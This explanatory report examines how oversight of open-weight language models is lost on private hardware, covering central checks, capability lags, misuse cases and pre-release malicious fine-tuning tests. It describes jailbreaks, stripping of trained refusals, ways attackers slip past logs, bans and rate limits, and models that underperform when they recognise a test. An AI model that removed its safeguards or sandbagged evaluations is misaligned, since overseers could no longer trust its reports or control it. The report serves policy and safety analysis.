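# Oversight of open-weight AI models run on privately owned hardware

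## Open-weight models and the machines that run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, usually billions of them, and whoever has them can run the model. Examples include Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, keeps the weights private. People use a closed model as a hosted model, sending text to a company's servers and getting text back.

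This difference determines who can oversee use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch requests, refuse them and shut customers out. Once a stranger has the file on their own computer, the company can do none of this, and it cannot recall the file. Oversight then has to act on the developer before publication, on the websites that distribute models, on the sale and rental of chips, on the private machine itself, or through the law. How much any of these can achieve depends on how big the models are, what they run on and how good they are.

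### What is in the file

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them through layers of weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights stay the same throughout. A copy on a home computer does the same arithmetic as a copy in a data centre, only more slowly, and it needs no connection to the developer.

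Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of data, to teach it a subject, a style or a task. It takes far less computing than the original training. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small file of extra ones, called an adapter, which the software loads on top. A machine can then hold one model and swap adapters as the work changes. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a study of gaming cards as servers for small firms, includes adapter switching as one of its three test workloads.

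A model that someone makes by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another is a derivative model. DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text that R1 had written, and published the result under its own name. (A parameter, for present purposes, is one weight.)

Compression mostly means quantisation, which rounds every weight to a coarser scale. Developers have commonly published weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file by half or three quarters, usually with a small loss of quality. Rounding much further seriously degrades the answers.

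The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights but keeps the training data and often the training code. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (September 2026) describes a survey by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative requires before it will call an AI system open source. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) also distinguishes the two terms, referring to "open-weight and Open Source AI". The missing data limits oversight because an outsider can test what a downloaded model does but cannot look up what it was trained on.

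Open-weight models can come with conditions on their use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, sorts the downloadable models in its database into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial ones. Terms can differ within one model family. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (September 2026), a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

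### Three places a model can run

Developers of open-weight models usually also run them on their own servers and sell access, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A third-party host is a company that serves someone else's open-weight model to customers from its own machines. Fireworks and Together are two examples, and Epoch's database lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 as served by these hosts. Private hardware means computers that the model's user owns and runs, from a home PC to a company's servers.

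Rented machines fall between third-party hosting and private hardware. *Running an open-source LLM in 2025*, a guide on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes two ways of renting. The customer can rent a virtual machine and configure everything on it, or pay for a managed service in which the cloud company handles the hosting. On the virtual machine, the customer chooses the model and the software, as an owner would. But the cloud company still owns the computer and has a record of who pays for it, so a regulator can ask the company about the customer.

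Most figures on the use of open-weight models come from hosts. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. Private machines send nothing to OpenRouter, so such counts don't measure use on private machines.

### How much memory a model takes

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, normally the memory on the graphics card or data-centre chip that does the arithmetic. The size follows from a simple rule:

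memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A byte holds eight bits, so a model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

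The rule gives a minimum, because a running model also needs working memory. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI added about 2 GB of overhead and a cache, where the software keeps intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. It also counted 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit files in practice, instead of 0.5. On those figures, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 17 GB for weights, 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead, or about 26.5 GB in all. That fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a 32 GB gaming card that cost under $2,500 at the time, but not on the older 24 GB RTX 4090. Epoch estimated that the 5090 could run models of up to roughly 40 billion parameters and the 4090 up to roughly 27 billion.

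Long texts lower those limits. Some reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, average 20,000 tokens per reply, and at that length the cache alone takes up about 16 GB. The 32-billion-parameter model then no longer fits even on the 5090, unless its owner compresses the cache or moves part of the load to the computer's ordinary memory, which slows output.

The largest open-weight models appear to need data-centre equipment. A trillion parameters at 4 bits take 500 GB. A common size of data-centre chip has 80 GB, so the weights alone fill six chips and part of a seventh. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits it would leave only 10 GB free across seven such chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 55 billion of its weights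 to produce each token. This reduces computation but saves hardly any memory, because the next token may need different weights.

Kimi K3 is larger still. Its file is about 1.56 TB at roughly 4 bits per weight, which would fill twenty 80 GB chips before counting working memory. Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more chips, while the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of NVIDIA's much larger GB300s. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla concluded that most people who have the file cannot run it. An ordinary company can run smaller releases, such as the compact version of Inkling, from the American firm Thinking Machines, which fits on one high-end data-centre chip with 180 GB of memory available.

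### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap is a matter of months, and the number of months depends on what one tests and how one counts.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, May 2026) compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability computed from many benchmark tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.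 Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Cyber capability is a narrower subject and closer to what worries governments. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The main one requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network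 result as weaker evidence because it rests on few networks, and because a stalled attack may reflect poor long-range planning as much as a lack of cyber skill. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Later figures fall in the same range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. On December 3, 2026, Raschka put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The same model had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew because closed models had held that score for another 29 days. Lags measured on launch day therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on later days,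 and Epoch's daily average is fairer. In Doubleword's *Prediction*, the company Doubleword had forecast that an open-weight model would be at the frontier on December 3.

Most of these numbers are probably too small, and Epoch gives two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions nobody outside has seen, than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their most capable models, so the best closed models may be more capable than any Epoch can score. Averages also hide weak spots. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, and The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2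 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber, though probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release. However, AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Most of these comparisons use the best open-weight model of any size, so they understate the lag for models on private hardware. Only Epoch's August 2025 study measures what can run on a single gaming card. Those models trailed the frontier by about 6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 on a ranking by users' preferences. Epoch warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer.

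That estimate is now old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject, included no successor as of late October 2026. Mozilla's figures from September 2026 are newer, but they are in points on Artificial Analysis's index, which should not be read as months. The best open-weight model overall was three points behind the closed leader. The gap was much wider for models that run on less hardware. The best one that fits on a single server scored 52.6, about 10 points behind the leader, and the best on a single chip scored 40, about 23 behind. Ahmad Osman also expected a lag on small hardware. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026, he forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, some 18 months after GLM-5.2 itself, and called that conservative.

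A lag in months also does not show whether a model is good enough to do harm or useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its business. In October 2026, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3, then half a year behind the frontier, to develop working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

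### Why people run models privately

Privacy is the most obvious motive for running a model locally. A hospital or law firm that uses its own machines sends no patient or client data to anyone else. A local model also works on a ship or in a laboratory with no outside connection.

Saving money is an uncertain motive for running open-weight models on private hardware. AISI calculated that, at developers' list prices, one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these prices are for hosted use. Someone with private hardware pays for the machine and electricity instead, and saves money only by keeping the machine busy.

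Some research requires the weights themselves, including safety research that looks inside a model, which a team at AISI does. Other users want independence from a supplier. A company that hosts a model can alter it, withdraw it or refuse a request, while a file on the user's own disk stays as it is. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, faced such refusals when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It first asked closed models for help, @IT reports, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) identifies the model it used instead as GLM-5.2.

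Control also seems to matter a lot to ordinary buyers. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 950 developers for Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Buyers put licence terms (31%) and ownership (26%) first. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product.

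## Which checks are lost when a model moves to private hardware

A download contains a model's weights and little else. The programs and staff that check a hosted model stay with the company that runs it, so most of the company's checks don't apply to a downloaded copy. The main exception is the model's tendency to refuse some requests, which comes from training and is part of the weights.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit how fast customers send requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. A third-party host has most of them because it runs the servers, but the host decides whether to use them, and the developer can require it to do so only as far as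 the model's licence allows.

The table gives what each party is able to do. Hosts and owners vary in what they actually do.

| Check | Developer's servers | Third-party host | Private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Developer can ask who a customer is | Host can ask; developer may never learn the answer | None once the user has the file |
| Usage logs | Developer stores requests and answers | Host chooses what to store | Owner can keep or delete them |
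| Input and output filters | Developer can screen every request | Host chooses whether to run them | Owner can leave them out |
| Rate limits | Developer caps each account | Host caps each account | Only the machine's speed |
| Account bans | Developer closes the account | Host closes it; the customer can try another host | No account to close |
| Later patches | Reach all users at once | Reach users when the host installs them | Reach owners who choose to install them |
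| Withdrawal | Ends access | Host may stop or carry on | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Present, with filters behind them | Present, unless the host serves an altered version | Present until someone removes them |
| Content labels | Developer can add them to outputs | Host can add them | Owner can usually omit them |
| Terms of use | Developer can enforce them with a ban | Host can enforce its own terms | Licence still applies, but breaches are hard to see |

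An owner can also set up its own checks. A hospital, for example, can give staff individual accounts on its server and log what they type. These checks constrain the staff but not the server's administrator.

### Identity checks, logs, limits and bans

Customers reach a hosted model through an account, on a website or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets the developer run know-your-customer checks, watch for misuse and enforce its usage policy. The developer stores each request with the account that sent it. Automated systems and staff look for suspicious patterns, and when they find one, the developer can slow the account down, close it or report the customer.

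Logs matter most when another check has already failed. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days with Fable 5, the model it opened to the general public in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it does this because it expects some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to succeed and relies on monitoring to find them quickly and shut them down.

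A customer using a hosted model cannot erase the developer's logs. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker who set OpenAI's coding tool to store fewer responses. The setting had no effect on the logs and safety signals in OpenAI's own systems. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware also owns the logs and can delete them.

Identity checks are easier to get round. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* describes criminals who take over companies' accounts on hosted models. These accounts belong to real customers, so they have already passed any identity check. A rate limit could still catch an intruder who sends unusually many requests, such as the attacker in one campaign who sent nearly 200,000 in two minutes. The hacker in Unit 42's case also reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's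 tools through a third-party proxy, which made his requests harder to trace.

Developers can also learn from the accounts they ban. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. A developer cannot do this for private copies because it never sees what their users try. A third-party host can ban a customer and learn from the case, but the customer may find the same open-weight model at another host.

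### Filters, refusals, labels and terms

Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. The server blocks anything the filters classify as dangerous. A developer can publish filters alongside its weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends publishing them to reduce accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and to give companies that build products on the model a ready-made safeguard.

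A developer that controls the server can also offer one model on different terms to different users. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. The two share the same underlying model, but certain safeguards are lifted for Mythos 5, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. To the extent that those safeguards are separate from the weights, anyone who held the weights could choose which version to run.

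A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals because they are part of its weights, which the developer changed during training by rewarding the model for declining certain requests. But an owner can change the weights again. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals, so an owner or host may lose them unintentionally.

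Content labels include watermarks, which are hidden patterns in an image or text, and metadata, which is information attached to the file. A hosting company can label everything that leaves its servers, but the owner of a private machine can usually generate the same content without a label. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can circumvent and remove labels, although labels remain useful for studying how AI-generated content spreads.

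Moving a model to private hardware weakens the enforcement of its terms of use more than their legal force. A hosting company that finds a breach can close the account the same day. An open-weight licence may forbid the same conduct and still applies to the person who downloaded the model, but the developer will probably learn of a breach only if its effects become public.

### Patches and the June 2026 suspension

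A developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of that model, but people who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

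A jailbreak can last much longer on private hardware. Mindgard, an AI security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the flaw on its own service, private copies would have kept it until their owners installed the new version.

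Withdrawal is the strongest of the central checks, and the US government tested it on June 12, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported shortly after midnight that they were down.

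The shutdown extended beyond Anthropic's website. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access in all regions. The National Law Review says companies that had built either model into their products could also expect interruptions. It calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls and that Anthropic had restored access by July 1.

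It is much less clear whether the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. It added that other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The case also showed the limits of Anthropic's identity checks. If the company had known more about its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans.

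No government could do the same to an open-weight model. It could order a model hub to remove the file, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that halting downloads would slow the spread, but existing copies would still work. Something similar happened in October 2026 with ARTEX, an open-source program that lets hackers direct AI models through an attack. Its developer withdrew the code because of misuse. Copies continued to circulate, including translated versions and a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX has no weights of its own, but people can copy and repost a weights file in the same way.

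### Theft, leaks and copying through outputs

A closed model can also end up on machines that its developer does not control. A thief can break into the developer's systems and copy the weights, or an employee or partner with legitimate access can leak them. The developer then loses the same checks as it would after publication, and it may not know that a copy exists. But a thief has reasons to keep the weights secret, in which case far fewer people can use them than after a public release.

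Hackers are interested in AI companies. In the title of its annual report on threats to the technology industry, the security firm CrowdStrike (2026) accuses China of stealing AI capabilities it cannot build. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. HuffPost Greece's *CrowdStrike* notes that the firm did not name the companies under attack, so outsiders cannot tell from that article whether anyone obtained a frontier model's weights.

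Distillation copies a model through its outputs and requires no break-in. The copier sends a hosted model many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes another model to produce similar ones. The practice is common in AI development, and DeepSeek used it with its own R1. Disputes arise when the copied model belongs to someone else. According to Intel 471, a threat intelligence firm, an early investigation into DeepSeek centred on OpenAI's API, through which Microsoft researchers suspected that someone had extracted data. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused China-based entities of covertly copying American models on an industrial scale, HuffPost Greece reports.

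Central checks can work against distillation only while the copier is collecting answers from the original model. Collecting them takes many requests, which logs and rate limits may reveal, and a ban can stop it. The copier chooses the training examples and can leave out every answer in which the original refused. Once the new model exists, the copier controls it completely.

Distillation can also reduce the hardware users need. R1 has 671 billion parameters, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. At 4 bits each, its weights take about 336 GB and need at least five 80 GB chips. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model fits on one large gaming card. It cannot do everything R1 can, but it gives some of R1's ability to people who could never run the original.

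### What the record of misuse contains

The clearest record of harm from modified open-weight models concerns images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (2024) among others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Foundation is a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. A hosting company's filters do little to stop someone who runs an altered model at home. The finding ranks tools by how common they are but does not give the number of people who use them. It also does not apply directly to language models, because image models are usually much smaller and easier to run.

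Evidence on hacking is more recent and harder to interpret. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on October 29, describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model. Over 11 days from October 17, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor companies. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reported about 140 victims, based on CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70% of targets were compromised. That estimate combines confirmed break-ins with those in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations.

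It is not known whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines. Ding and Anderson's November 2026 Bloomberg article does not say that it did, though it could give that impression by mentioning the campaign soon after explaining that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally. The available details slightly favour a hosted service. CrowdStrike calls the second model "commercial", and The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike sees ARTEX as a tool to pair with commercially available models. iTnews reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it connects to models from Anthropic and OpenAI or to any service with an OpenAI-style interface. Common programs for running a model privately also offer that interface, so the group could still have run DeepSeek itself.

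ARTEX's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. If DeepSeek or a third-party host served the model, that company could have seen the traffic, limited it and closed the account, but no AI company could have done so if the attackers ran the model themselves. Until it is known who ran the model, the campaign is evidence that hackers use an open-weight model, but not that private hardware helped them avoid central checks.

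Unit 42's case is clearer because the hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed his working files to the internet. The hacker, based in Zhuhai, China, used DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable servers. He could have downloaded an open-weight version, but his settings sent the requests to DeepSeek's own hosted API. The agent's autonomous attacks failed, although he broke into other organisations by hand. OpenAI refused requests that violated its policies and disabled an account it believes was his. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed him towards the most permissive model. The weak checks on DeepSeek's hosted service helped him, and he did not need private hardware.

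Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told Bloomberg reporters in an interview carried by NDTV that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", while the guardrails on Western models take much more effort to bypass. According to OODA Loop's summary of TeamT5's findings, researchers could not always identify which model the hackers had used. Deepwatch, another security firm, describes a campaign that combined DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for carrying out tasks on a computer. Counts of attacks by "Chinese models" or "open models" can therefore include attacks that used hosted models, attacks that combined different tools, and attacks where researchers guessed which model was used.

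One case may involve a model on an attacker's own server. The Russian security firm Kaspersky investigated attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, in which the attackers took control of the victim's administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent. Help Net Security writes that the language model ran on the server from which the attackers sent commands. If that is accurate, central checks played no part in this case. But writers sometimes describe a model as running on a server when the server only runs a program that calls a model hosted elsewhere.

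CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a label for models altered to remove their refusals. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The count includes duplicates, since uploaders often post the same model in several compressed sizes, and it omits altered models listed under other names. The listings show that these models are available, but not who downloaded them or why. Some users have lawful reasons to want fewer refusals, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in.

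### Whether capabilities "escape" oversight

Developers lose control over copies of a model once people download its weights. But many people use open-weight models through hosts that can log, filter and ban. The warning that dangerous capabilities "escape" oversight once the weights are public, which critics of open-weight models sometimes give, is therefore too broad. It can also wrongly suggest that hosted models are under firm control.

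Anthropic's own disclosures, including the biological misuse of 2026, are the best evidence of that. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that manipulated Claude into carrying out real intrusions with little human oversight. This happened on Anthropic's servers with central checks in place, so the company could at least find the activity, study it and publish what it knew. The public record is biased because hosting companies can report the misuse they detect, while misuse on private hardware comes to light mainly through victims, police or an attacker's mistake. A shortage of confirmed private cases is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

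Publishing a model's weights also allows another kind of oversight, in which outsiders study the model itself. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities and that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers'. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and said he thought the opposite at least as likely. The companies have a good case about research on the model itself, because outsiders can examine the same file that everyone else uses. But researchers cannot learn from the file what a particular owner is doing with it.

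Hardware is a more practical limit. A home user with one gaming card cannot run a model as large as Kimi K3. Someone who rents the equipment is known to the cloud company, and someone who buys it needs enough money and a way to get the chips. For now, this prevents most individuals from running the largest models, though they can still run smaller and distilled ones. Hardware is much less of an obstacle for a state-backed espionage group, which can afford the machines and has the strongest reasons to keep its requests off other people's servers.

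## Testing and protecting a model before its weights are published

A developer can retrain, delay or cancel a model only until its weights are published. Before then, it has to run any tests that might change its decision to release the model and add any protections that downloaded copies are meant to have.

Within legal limits, the developer also makes this decision alone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) compared practice in the EU, the US, China and the UK and found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

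### Testing the model as a misuser could change it

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Those results apply to the model as released, but a determined misuser will modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accounts for such changes. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then tested the result. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

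OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training systems and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, applying their company's best methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models due for release. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training reinforces whatever succeeds. One round of this training brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. For biology, the team added specialist material and practice with a web browser. For hacking, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that gave away the answers.

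The team compared the altered model with three open-weight models that were already available (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Much better on many tests | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
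| o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests, behind on the rest | Behind on every test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by little | No comparison |
| Human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind on finding errors in laboratory protocols | No measured baseline |

Testing a model only as released can understate what it can do once altered. On one biology test, which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, experts score roughly 20%. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI released scores about zero because it refuses to answer, but the altered version scored higher than the experts.

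In hacking, however, removing refusals did not improve the model's results, because the original model had not refused any of the tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, and extra hacking practice did not fix them. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss on two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could alter the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model fell short of High, and on most biology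 tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. This weakens their conclusion that the model stays below High. They also did not fine-tune the rival models, which exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, so their finding that it added little to existing open models is probably more reliable. The altered gpt-oss may have been only slightly below High. On average, it matched o3 in four further biology tests run with help from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

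A worst-case test is shown to be weak when someone else gets more capability out of the same weights. Outsiders can check this after publication if the developer reports its scores before and after fine-tuning and how much effort it spent. Before publication, only people with full access to the weights can check. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend giving auditors that access and repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which is reasonable only if little changed afterwards. Newer models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score can mean that the model performed below its ability.

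Some later developers have run similar tests. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company describes training its models only to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking, which is a harder test. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

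Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. They also criticise OpenAI for judging its model against its own framework without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, which partly answers this criticism, but OpenAI still set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

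### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little risk, and withholding the new one protects nobody. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on this argument, which is sound but incomplete.

How much Kimi K3 adds to existing tools depends heavily on which tools count as existing. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that K3 trailed the leading US models, also compared it with an older open-weight model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the figures for one simulated attack. The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average, K3 averaged 17, and GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader in hacking, reached step 11. K3 therefore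 added a good deal to what people could download, though nothing beyond what the best closed models could already do. The gap between K3 and GLM-5.2 may be larger than six steps suggest, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

A closed model is a fair baseline only for people who can misuse it. An attacker whose accounts keep getting banned gains more from K3 than the comparison with US models implies, and more than a group with a steady supply of stolen accounts does.

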